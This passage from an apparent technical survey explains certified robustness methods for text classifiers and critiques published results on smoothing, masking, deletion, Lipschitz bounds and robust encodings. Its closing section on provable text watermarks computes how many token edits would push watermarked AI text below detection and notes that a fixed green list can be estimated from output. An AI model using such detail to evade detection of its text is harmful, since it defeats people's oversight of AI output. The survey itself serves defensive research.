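5. Subtract the largest drop that any permitted edit could cause. If more than one half remains, the label keeps its majority under every edit in the perturbation set.

The fresh batch is needed because a label may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its support.

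Suppose f classifies 4,500 of 5,000 variants as positive. Under the usual Clopper-Pearson method, the lower limit at 95% confidence is the lowest true probability of a positive classification that would produce at least 4,500 positives 5% of the time. Here that limit is about 0.893.

The remaining 5% is the risk that the draws were misleadingly favourable. If the limit is correct, every permitted edit fails, so the 5% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Over 1,000 test texts, the method could wrongly certify up to 50 on average. The actual number is usually much lower, because the risk approaches 5% only for texts whose true probability is just below what the certificate needs.

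The certificate also applies to a vote over all possible variants, while a working system uses only a sample of them. If an attack lowers the correct label's probability to 0.51, the certificate still holds, but a vote of 1,000 variants would choose the wrong label about a quarter of the time.

The method uses only the labels that f returns, so black-box access is enough. It works with BERT or with a model available only through a paid interface. However, the base classifier must classify text well when words are masked or replaced, so researchers usually train it on randomly altered text, which they can't do with a closed model.

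### SAFER: voting over synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word of the text with a random word from a set of related words. Suppose the sets for "moving" and "touching" have 100 words each and share 90 of them. We can pair the random draws for the two words so that they agree 90% of the time. Whenever they agree, the two variants are identical and f gives them the same label. Swapping "moving" for "touching" therefore can't change any label's probability by more than 0.1.

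If the attacker swaps several words, the draws must agree at every one of them. Let q₁, …, q_R be the overlaps for the R words where the attacker can do most damage, each measured against the word's least similar permitted synonym. No probability can then change by more than

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

With two labels, the winning label needs a probability above one half plus this amount. With more labels, a lead of twice the amount over the runner-up is enough, because the attack can lower one probability and raise the other. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve the bound using the vote probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities would reach it.

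The product shrinks quickly. If every word in a 200-word review had an overlap of 0.99, the product would be 0.13 and no certificate would be possible. The way Ye and colleagues build the sets still lets them certify long reviews against an attacker who may swap every word at once. They follow chains of synonyms from each word, and if a chain connects at most K words, all of those words get the same set. A swap within such a group has an overlap of exactly 1 and doesn't affect the vote. Only words in larger groups, where each word gets its own K nearest neighbours, weaken the bound.

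A larger K makes more groups fit completely, but it also lets the random variants drift further from the original. The results for a convolutional network on IMDB show both effects:

| K | Accuracy on unedited text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Under the same synonym rules, Jia and colleagues' interval method certified 79.74%, and the simplex method of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues certified 78.74%. Smoothing therefore gains little on this kind of network. Its advantage is that it also works on BERT, where it certified 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the two interval methods.

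Ye and colleagues also report that TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%, and argue that their smoothed version must keep at least 87.35% under that attack. This holds only if TextFooler uses their synonyms. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) report that TextFooler cut the IMDB accuracy of a BERT-based SAFER classifier from 91.8% to 23.8%. This does not contradict the theorem, because TextFooler accepts looser synonyms than SAFER does, so its edits can fall outside the perturbation set.

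### The masking bound

Masking words removes the need for a synonym list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which keeps a random selection of words and replaces the rest with a placeholder. BERT's original training already included such placeholders. The attacker may replace a limited number of words with anything, including misspellings.

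Suppose a text has n words, each variant keeps s of them, and the attacker has changed at most d. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the kept words, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to pick s items from n. If exactly d words have changed, C(n − d, s) of these choices avoid every changed word. So the kept words avoid all the changes with probability

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

In those cases the variant of the original and the variant of the edited text are identical, because the placeholders hide every difference. The labels are identical too. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, whose share is

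Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Therefore, no label's probability can change by more than Δ. With two labels, a certificate requires the top label's probability to exceed ½ + Δ. The bound still holds if the attacker changes fewer than d words, because Δ is then smaller.

For a 100-word text and variants that each keep 10 of the words, Δ is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.42 for five and 0.48 for six. At six, the winning label needs almost 98% of the vote for a certificate. At seven, Δ is 0.53 and the label would need more than 100%, so six changed words is the most that can be certified in this example, however good the classifier is.

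A small sample can lower the ceiling further. If all 100 variants get the same label, the 95% lower confidence limit is only 0.970, which is enough for five words but not six.

The ceiling depends mainly on the share of words kept and hardly on the text's length. With 10% kept, it is also 6 for a text of 1,000 words. Hiding more words raises the ceiling, but f then has to predict the label from less text. For a text of 100 words, the ceiling is 3 if variants keep 20 words and 12 if they keep 5.

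The seven-word film review shows how demanding this is. Keeping three words gives only 35 variants, so we can count them all without sampling. A single changed word is visible in 15 of them, which makes Δ about 0.43. A certificate for one change requires f to classify at least 33 of the 35 variants as positive. "Moving," the only word that expresses an opinion, is hidden in 20 variants, and f would have to classify at least 18 of those as positive. The certificate would also cover "A boring film from start to finish," so it would prove that the classifier wrongly labels that review positive.

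The bound is pessimistic because it counts a vote as lost whenever even one changed word is visible in that variant. Zeng and colleagues observe that an attack often fails when some of its changes are hidden. In the 100-word example with six changes, 48% of variants show at least one change, but only about one in six million shows all six. Using this difference in the proof would require more information about f.

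### A smaller factor that is only estimated

Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying Δ by a factor β, which is at most 1:

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ.

Among the variants that show at least one changed position, β is the share that f labels c when the variants are made from the original text. The inequality holds because an attack can remove only votes that c received on the original text.

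β depends on which positions the attacker changes, so a proof needs its largest value over every possible choice. A 100-word text has about 75 million ways to choose five positions. An earlier version of the paper, by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), instead averages β over 200 random choices. On AG News this average was almost identical to p_c(x), so the method uses p_c(x) in place of β.

For any classifier, the average of β over all choices of d positions equals p_c(x) exactly. This is because every variant keeps the same number of words, so each one overlaps with the same number of position sets and counts equally in the average. The close match on AG News therefore had to occur, and it is not evidence about the worst choice. The largest β can't be below the average, so p_c(x) is never a cautious substitute for it.

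This can produce a false certificate. Suppose the sentiment of a 100-word review depends on five words, and each variant keeps ten words. At least one of the five is visible in 41.6% of variants, and f always predicts "positive" for these. When none is visible, it predicts "positive" 80% of the time. The overall probability of "positive" is therefore 0.416 + 0.8 × 0.584 = 0.883. With p_c(x) as the factor, the method subtracts 0.883 × 0.416 and gets 0.516, which is above 0.5, so it certifies the prediction against five changes. But an attacker who reverses those five words can flip the prediction for every variant that shows at least one of them. This lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.467 and makes the overall prediction negative.

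The estimated factor lowers the vote share that a certificate needs, but it does not raise the ceiling:

| Words changed | Δ | Share needed, proved bound | Share needed, estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.53 | impossible | impossible |

Texts that pass the stricter test are still certified. For texts that pass only the looser test, the method estimates what would happen if the attacker picked positions at random.

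*CluCERT*, which applies smoothing to large language models, has a similar factor called γ. Its proof defines γ as the largest probability that the two predictions differ, over all pairs of texts within d changes and all variants that show a change. This definition covers every attack, but for a deterministic classifier the probability for any given pair is either 0 or 1, so a single pair with different predictions makes γ equal to 1 and returns the ordinary bound. *CluCERT* then replaces γ with p_c(x) too, assuming that the position of the changes is roughly independent of the prediction. Attackers choose words because they influence the prediction, so this assumption is least plausible for attacked texts, where the certificate matters most.

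Two other steps in *CluCERT* lack a proof. First, it fills the hidden positions with synonyms instead of placeholders, but the argument requires the two variants to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. A synonym chosen for a hidden "moving" will usually differ from one chosen for a hidden "boring", so the change still affects the variant. Second, the method groups the variants by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. The masking bound limits how far an attack can move the vote over all variants, but the attack could also change which variants form the largest group.

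### How many words masking certifies

In their main result, Zeng and colleagues certify more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the film-review sentences in SST-2 against any change to two. Both word counts may be one too high. *MaskPure* (2024), which builds on RanMASK, reports a median of one certified word for RanMASK on AG News when it hides only 40% of the words. This is impossible under the bound. A changed word would be visible in about 60% of variants, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 0.4, and the estimated factor doesn't help.

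The reason may be that the procedure in the 2021 version, read literally, returns a d that is one too high. It tries d = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the test fails, then returns the d that failed instead of the last one that passed. *CERT-ED* (2024), whose own method deletes words instead of masking them, re-ran RanMASK and got medians of two words with 80% of the text hidden and four with 90%. *MaskPure* gives three and five at the same rates. The classifiers may differ, but counting one word too many would explain both this gap and the impossible result.

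The re-run also covers longer texts, including spam emails and satirical news. It used 4,000 variants per text for certification and a base classifier built on RoBERTa:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy, 90% hidden | Median certified words, 80% hidden | 90% hidden | 95% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
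| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 2 | 4 | 7 |

For spam, the medians of three and six words are the highest possible at those rates, so a better classifier could not improve them. A spam email apparently contains so many clues that a tenth of its words is enough to identify it. Film reviews are about as long, but their sentiment seems to depend on fewer words. With 95% of the words hidden, the IMDB classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

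### Text-CRS: shuffling words and adding noise to vectors

SAFER and RanMASK cover only replaced words. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend smoothing to reordering, insertion and deletion. They describe a text by two objects, a list of word vectors and a permutation that says where each vector goes. Each type of edit changes one or both of these, and each gets its own random variants:

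| Edit | Random variants | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonyms, with closer ones more likely | Sum of the synonyms' ranks |
| Reordering | Words shuffled within groups | Total number of places moved |
| Insertion | All words shuffled, Gaussian noise added to the vectors | Places moved, and distance between old and new vectors |
| Deletion | All words shuffled, some vectors set to zero | Places moved, and number of words deleted |

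For substitution, a synonym's rank is 1 for the closest to the original word, 2 for the next closest, and so on. Let A be the lower limit for the top label's probability and B the upper limit for the runner-up's. One of the formulas for the radius is −(1/ε) × ln(1 − A + B), where a smaller ε spreads the random choices over more synonyms. At the study's medium noise level, ε is 0.05, so if A is 0.95 and B is 0.05, the radius is about 46. An attacker could replace 11 words with their fourth-closest synonyms, for a total rank of 44, without changing the prediction.

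For insertion, the vectors have a radius of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)),

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the same probabilities and σ = 1, this is about 1.64. The formula comes from image classification. Here it measures the distance between an inserted word's vector and the vector it displaces, and an attacker can insert any word at all.

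Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a radius covers few words. For BERT, a certificate with a radius of 2 covered about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, and about 11% of those from its 50 nearest. With a radius of 0.2, their LSTM withstood only about 7% of insertions drawn from the three nearest neighbours.

The limit on movement can be even more restrictive. Suppose a text fills all 100 places in the classifier's input and an attacker inserts one word at the beginning. The first 99 words each move back one place and the 100th drops out. In *Text-CRS*, the new word's vector takes the dropped word's slot and moves 99 places to the front, so the total movement is 198 places. The radius for movement can't exceed the size of the shuffled group, which is at most 100. The certificate therefore never covers this insertion, even if the vote is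 unanimous and the inserted word is harmless.

*CERT-ED* translates the insertion certificate into edit distance and finds a radius of zero, so the certificate doesn't guarantee the prediction against every insertion of even one word. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues cite this analysis and write that such certificates "typically fail to cover edit distance perturbations of any magnitude". The certificates may still be correct for the distances they measure, but the objection is that attackers are limited by number of edits, and these certificates don't cover every attack of even one edit.

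This changes how to read the certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report. The results below are for BERT at the lowest noise level:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Text-CRS, reordering | Text-CRS, insertion | Text-CRS, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
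| IMDB | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The comparison doesn't give a radius. Several of the figures are as high as ordinary accuracy or higher, so they probably count every correctly classified text with any radius above zero. SAFER's 90.2% on Amazon is also far above the 24.92% that Ye and colleagues certified with a convolutional network when the attacker could change every word. The stronger base classifier and differences between the two Amazon collections may explain part of the gap, but a much weaker attacker probably explains some of it too. In a separate plot by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

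They also tested the classifiers on texts that successful attacks had edited. SAFER correctly classified and certified 83.8% of TextFooler's IMDB examples, and *Text-CRS* 84.4%. These attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier. When Moon and colleagues used TextFooler to attack the SAFER classifier directly, its accuracy fell to 23.8%.

### Cost and results on large language models

Smoothing runs the classifier thousands of times per text instead of once. RanMASK uses 1,000 variants to choose a label and 5,000 to certify it at 95% confidence. *Text-CRS* uses 100 to choose a label and 100,000 to certify it at 99.9% confidence, so certifying 500 texts takes about 50 million runs. The certification experiments in *CERT-ED* took about 250 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and RanMASK took about three times as long as deletion, which gives the classifier shorter texts. A system that only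 needs predictions can use far fewer variants. Zeng and colleagues used 100 when they tested RanMASK under attack.

Each variant sent to a commercial language model is a paid query. *CluCERT* tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts from each dataset with 1,000 variants per text, or two million variants per dataset. To save work, it first uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. The radius is then measured in changes to this shortened text. One change to the full text might alter which words are kept, and so count as several changes to the shortened text.

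The average radii were as follows. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that asks a language model to fill in the hidden words, and GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping the variants by meaning adds only about a tenth of a word to the radius, so most of the improvement over RanMASK comes from filling the gaps with synonyms. Drawing the synonyms from a word list also made *CluCERT* about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. But the masking proof does not cover the synonyms or the grouping, and all these radii depend on the estimated factor, so they are better read as estimates of stability than as certificates. For GSM8K, the stated perturbation set also allows an attacker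 to replace a number in the problem, which would usually change the correct answer.

*CluCERT* also did better than RanMASK under attack. On AG News, with the open model Vicuna as the base classifier, TextBugger, which makes small character and word edits, succeeded against 29.8% of texts with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK. Such results can overstate the robustness of any voting classifier. Zeng and colleagues found that a majority vote sometimes disrupts attacks that use the classifier's score to change one word at a time, much as extreme confidence did in Raina and colleagues' tests.

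## Certificates against insertions, deletions and typing errors

Adding "very" to the film review gives "A very moving film from start to finish". The correct label is still positive, but every word after "very" has moved one place. If a classifier's input has a fixed number of slots, with blanks after the last word, the two versions differ in seven of them. A certificate that counts replaced words would need a radius of 7 to cover this single insertion.

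Masking cannot cover an insertion at any radius. Each placeholder replaces one hidden word, so every masked variant of the original review has seven positions and every masked variant of the longer one has eight. The masking bound relies on variants that both texts share, and these two share none. As *CERT-ED* points out, inserting one word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions.

### Deleting words at random

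Deleting words instead of masking them solves this problem. If only "film" and "finish" are left, both versions of the review become "film finish", which doesn't reveal how long the text was. *RS-Del* (2023) used this idea to build a form of randomised smoothing for sequences of any kind. It used two labels and applied the method to malware. *CERT-ED* adapted the method to text and to any number of labels.

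The method deletes each word independently with probability q and keeps the rest in order. The vote over the variants then works as it does with masking.

The proof depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. For the "moving" and "boring" versions of the review, it is "A film from start to finish". If random deletion removes "moving" from one and "boring" from the other, the same six words remain, each with the same chance of being deleted. The two texts then produce the same variants with the same probabilities.

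The random variants used for smoothing don't have to imitate the attack. Huang and colleagues explain that smoothing only requires nearby texts to produce overlapping sets of variants, and random deletion does this even when the attacker inserts or replaces words.

### How many edits the vote can absorb

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label to a random variant of the original text. Suppose the attacker replaces r words. The deletion removes all r of those words with probability q^r, and at least one is left with probability 1 − q^r. In the worst case, every variant that still contains one of them had the correct label before the attack and loses it afterwards. The probability of the correct label is therefore still at least

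p − 1 + q^r.

With two labels, the prediction is safe if this is above one half. Suppose p is 0.98. At q = 0.9, six replaced words leave at least 0.98 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.511, and seven leave only 0.458, so the certified radius is 6. At q = 0.95, twelve replaced words leave 0.520 and thirteen leave 0.493, so the radius is 12. (In practice p is a lower confidence limit from a sample, as with masking. With more than two labels, the lead over the runner-up must exceed 2 × (1 − q^r).)

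Insertions and deletions have their own bounds. If the attacker adds r words, the random deletion removes them all with probability q^r, and what is left behaves exactly like the original. If the attacker removes r words, the edited text behaves like the original in the cases where those words had been deleted anyway. With p = 0.98 and two labels, the bounds give these radii:

| Edit to the original | Correct label keeps at least | Radius, q = 0.9 | Radius, q = 0.95 |
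|---|---|---|---|
| Replace r words | p − 1 + q^r | 6 | 12 |
| Insert r words | p × q^r | 6 | 13 |
| Delete r words | 1 − (1 − p)/q^r | 30 | 62 |

Replacement does the most damage, so a certificate for any mixture of edits uses the first row.

The bounds in the last two rows swap when a system certifies a text that an attacker may already have edited. The certificate must then cover every original the text could have come from, a set that Zargarbashi and colleagues call the inverse ball. If the attacker inserted words, getting back to the original means deleting them, so the more generous bound applies to insertions.

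### What deleting most of a text costs

The deletion rate q limits the certified radius r, because even a unanimous vote can't be certified once q^r falls to one half. At a rate of 50%, not even one replaced word is certifiable. At 90%, the maximum radius is 6, the same as for masking 90% of a 100-word text. Deletion therefore extends the certificate to insertions and deletions without lowering the maximum radius for replacements.

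A high rate leaves the classifier little to read. *CERT-ED* trained RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words and measured accuracy on unedited texts and the median certified radius, in words:

| Words deleted | Ceiling | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231 words) | Spam emails (228 words) | Satirical news (385 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.8%, radius 0 | 94.3%, radius 0 | 98.2%, radius 0 | 95.0%, radius 0 |
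| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, radius 2 | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 | 95.6%, radius 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, radius 3 | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 | 93.2%, radius 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, radius 3 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 | 92.1%, radius 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, radius 0 | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 | 85.8%, radius 16 |

Accuracy on AG News collapses at a deletion rate of 99% because a 38-word text loses every word in about 68% of its variants. The vote therefore mostly records the label that the classifier gives to an empty text. With four topics, that label is right a quarter of the time. The same problem would arise for the seven-word film review at a rate of 90%, where 48% of its variants would be empty.

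As with masking, spam filtering tolerates heavy deletion much better than sentiment classification does. The spam filter loses almost nothing until the last row, while the IMDB classifier loses five points at 90% deletion, where its median radius is two words.

Deletion and masking give similar radii at the same rate. At a 90% rate on AG News, masking has a slightly larger median radius, four words against three, probably because placeholders preserve the spacing between the remaining words. On long texts, the placeholders seem to make classification harder. Masking 95% of the words reduces IMDB accuracy to chance, while deleting the same share keeps it at 85.6%.

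A median also hides how quickly certified accuracy falls. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the deletion certificate on AG News, alongside a cheaper substitute that uses a single run of the network to decide whether to certify a text:

| Radius | Deletion certificate, certified accuracy | Cheap substitute, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
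| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The substitute covers only insertions, and its guarantee holds on average, not for each text. In the long run, at most 5% of all texts may be approved even though an edit has changed the prediction. This limit is weak when approvals are rare. At radius 5, the substitute approved only 4.5% of all texts, and the measured rate of false approvals was 3.3% of all texts, so nearly three quarters of its approvals could have been wrong.

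### Deletion smoothing under attack

Attacks often change more words than a certificate covers, so *CERT-ED* also measured accuracy under attack. On AG News, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 22.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, 48.5% for one that masks 90% of the words in its input, and 56.1% for one that deletes 90% of them.

Under CLARE, an attack that can also insert words, accuracy was 77.3% with masking and 67.9% with deletion. This is surprising because deletion smoothing was designed to handle insertions. The test gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted an attack as failed if it ran out of time. Deletion runs about three times as fast as masking, so it faced a stronger attack, with CLARE making 8,891 queries on average against deletion and 4,253 against masking. On satirical news, every CLARE attack on either defence ran out of time, so the 93.2% accuracy reported for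 deletion there is its accuracy on unedited text.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A rate of 90% leaves about four words of a 38-word news item and about 100 words of a 1,000-word article. The article could lose far more. Huang and colleagues therefore make the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. In their method, AdaptDel, the rate for a text of n words is

the larger of q₀ and 1 − k/n,

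where q₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words left from a text of average length. For spam emails with q₀ = 0.9, k is 23. An email of 460 words then has a rate of 95% and one of 1,000 words a rate of 97.7%, which leaves about 23 words of each. The ceiling for replaced words rises from 6 to 13 and 29.

The earlier proof no longer covers insertions and deletions, because an edit that changes the length also changes the rate. The original and the edited text can still produce the same variant, but with different probabilities. Huang and colleagues group the shared variants by the number of words they contain, since this determines how much each one's probability changes. They then assume the worst case, where the votes for the correct label came from the variants that become rarest, and add up the votes that are left. The result depends only on the lengths of the two texts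 and of their longest common subsequence, so a program can check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements without running the classifier again. When the attacker only replaces words, the length and the rate stay the same, and the simple bound applies almost exactly.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts the training texts into bins by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each bin. The study used RoBERTa, with 1,000 variants per text to choose a label and 4,000 to certify it. The fixed rate and AdaptDel's minimum rate were both 90%:

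| Texts | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, mean radius 0.75 | 57.0%, mean radius 0.99 | 56.2%, mean radius 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, mean radius 2.35 | 88.0%, mean radius 2.86 | 88.1%, mean radius 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, mean radius 5.03 | 97.7%, mean radius 6.25 | 96.9%, mean radius 12.35 |
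| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, mean radius 4.94 | 97.9%, mean radius 5.65 | 95.1%, mean radius 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that the mean certified radius grew by over 50% on average. Averaged across the four datasets, the mean radius is about 23% larger with AdaptDel than with the fixed rate, and about 71% larger with AdaptDel+. Nearly all of AdaptDel+'s gain comes from the spam and unreliable news datasets.

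They also report certified regions up to 30 orders of magnitude larger, measured by the number of texts that a certificate covers. This figure makes the improvement look much larger than it is. For a 228-word email in which an attacker may replace any word with any of 50,265 words, the increase corresponds to only four or five more edits, and nearly all the added texts are gibberish. One replacement can produce about 11.5 million different texts, and one insertion about as many again, so each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million, or seven orders of magnitude.

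A fixed rate can achieve most of that gain. Raising it from 90% to 95%, as *CERT-ED* had already done, brings the median region for spam to within six orders of magnitude of AdaptDel+'s, a difference of less than one edit. The fixed rate is also slightly more accurate on spam, at 97.8% against 96.9%, and the results for unreliable news are similar. Adapting the rate helps mainly with texts much longer than average.

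AdaptDel+ is also faster, certifying a text in about two seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with three to five seconds for the fixed rate and nine to fifteen for masking. But the larger radii did not make attacks harder. Under TextFooler attacks on 200 IMDB reviews, accuracy was 48.5% for AdaptDel and 53.0% for the fixed rate, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

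LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only one run and no sampling, whereas smoothing needs thousands of runs. It counts edits to characters, not words.

The margin is the predicted label's score minus the next-highest score. LipsLev finds a Lipschitz constant G, meaning that one character edit in any text can change the margin by at most G. If the margin is 3 and G is 1.2, two edits can lower the margin by at most 2.4, so the prediction stays the same. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

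LipsLev computes G by bounding the effect of one edit layer by layer. The first layer turns each character into a vector. Replacing a character moves its vector by the distance between the two characters' vectors, while inserting or deleting one adds or removes a whole vector. The largest of these changes bounds the effect of one edit on the first layer's output. Each convolutional layer, and the final layer that computes the scores, can then enlarge the change by at most a factor that depends on its weights. G is the product of the first layer's bound and these factors. To compare sequences with different numbers of vectors inside the network, LipsLev uses an extension of edit distance in which inserting a vector adds its length to the total and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors.

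Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. One network trained on film-review sentences was 87.2% accurate, but its G was 129 and the method certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. On the same sentences, this reduced accuracy to 66.6%.

For a single character edit, they could also test every edited text, up to 85,686 of them for one AG News item. This gives the exact robust accuracy to compare with the certificate. For two edits the number of texts is too large, and an attack gives an upper bound instead:

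| Texts | Accuracy, unedited | One edit, every version checked | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

On AG News, the certificate misses more than a third of the texts that are robust to one edit. It is loose because it uses the same G for every text, so G must allow for the most damaging edit that could occur anywhere. Interval bounds, adapted to handle insertions and deletions, certified more texts than LipsLev on IMDB (61.50%) but fewer on AG News (29.10%). They work only for a single edit, and checking every edited version is slightly faster, so there is no reason to use them here.

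LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It certified an AG News text in about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for checking every version of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the method as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, but by their own timings it is about 900 to 165,000 times as fast, or three to five orders of magnitude.

The method covers only convolutional networks. Transformers are harder to certify, partly because the standard attention operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most transformers also group characters into tokens before the first layer, and one typing error can change the grouping, so the bound would have to account for that step too.

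### Comparing characters with words

A LipsLev radius of 2 covers "movnig" and "boring" but not "touching", which is four character edits from "moving". A deletion radius of 1 covers all three, because each replaces one word.

A certified radius in word edits implies one in character edits. Changing a letter alters one word. Inserting a space into "moving" gives "mov ing", which counts as two word edits, one replacement and one insertion. Deleting the space between two words also counts as two word edits. No character edit counts as more than two word edits, so a radius of two words covers any single character edit and a radius of four covers any two.

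This allows a rough comparison. When smoothing deleted 90% of the words, at least half of the AG News texts had a certified radius of three words or more, which covers any edit to a single character. LipsLev certifies 38.80% against one character edit, and its classifier is 17 points less accurate on unedited text. Huang and colleagues likewise judge its accuracy and guarantees much weaker than those of smoothing. However, LipsLev needs only one run, compared with 5,000 for smoothing.

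### Giving typing variants the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) protects against typing errors by using a fixed function to replace each word with a code, so that the classifier receives only the codes. If "moving", "movnig" and "mooving" all have the same code, the classifier receives the same input for all three and must give the same answer. The proof does not require the network's weights or random variants of the text, so it works with BERT or any other classifier trained on the codes. It also allows a typing error in every word at once, whereas a certificate based on edit distance would cover only a few errors.

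The codes are hard to choose. If all the variants of a word must share its code, "moving" and "boring" must have the same code because "boving" is a variant of both, and the classifier can't use them to tell praise from criticism. Chains of such overlaps can join many words, as chains of synonyms do. Jones and colleagues describe this as a conflict between stability (typing errors rarely change the code) and fidelity (the codes carry enough information for the task).

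One of their solutions splits some of the chains and allows certain words to have a few possible codes. If two words in the film review have two possible codes each and the other five have one, the attacker can produce only four different inputs. Running the classifier on all four shows whether the review is robust.

Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes had an average robust accuracy of 71.3% against every combination of the typing errors considered. An earlier defence that corrects spelling had an accuracy of only 35.3% under a simple attack. The guarantee doesn't cover synonyms or inserted words. It also doesn't cover added or missing spaces, because the function encodes one word at a time.

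### Edits to watermarked text

A watermark detector can also come with a guarantee against edits. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) uses a secret key to divide a language model's vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest. In the simplest case, each part is half the vocabulary. During generation, a small bonus makes green tokens appear more often. The division never changes, and the detector only has to count green tokens.

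In a text written without the watermark, about half of the tokens should be green. If G of a text's n tokens are green, the detector computes a z-score, which measures how far G lies above n/2 in standard deviations:

z = (G − n/2) / (√n/2).

Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, and the detector flags texts with a z-score of at least 4. The standard deviation is 7.07, so the z-score is 40/7.07 = 5.66. The detector still flags the text if at least 129 tokens are green. Replacing one token can remove at most one green token, so detection survives any 11 substitutions. A twelfth could leave 128 green tokens and a z-score of 3.96.

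The reasoning is the same as in LipsLev, with the number of spare green tokens as the margin. Insertions and deletions do less damage because they also change n. The attacker would need to insert 21 non-green tokens or delete 28 green ones to escape detection. The text is still detected after any mixture of 11 edits.

The guarantee is this strong because the green part is fixed. In an earlier design by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the preceding token determines which tokens are green. Replacing one token can then lower the green count by two, because the next token may also stop being green, and the same text would be safe against only five substitutions. However, a fixed division lets an attacker who collects enough of the model's output estimate which tokens are green. This matters beyond the guaranteed 11 edits, because someone who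 replaces random tokens with other random tokens removes only about 0.2 green tokens per edit and would need about 60 edits to bring this text below the threshold.

A paraphrase of a 200-token text can easily change more than 11 tokens, and the guarantee no longer applies if it does. One typing error can count as several edits if the tokenizer splits the misspelled word into pieces. The guarantee covers only the detection of watermarked text. It doesn't stop somebody from substituting green tokens into a person's writing until the detector flags it, which would take 29 substitutions in a 200-token text with 100 green tokens. It also doesn't apply to text from models whose developers don't add a watermark.

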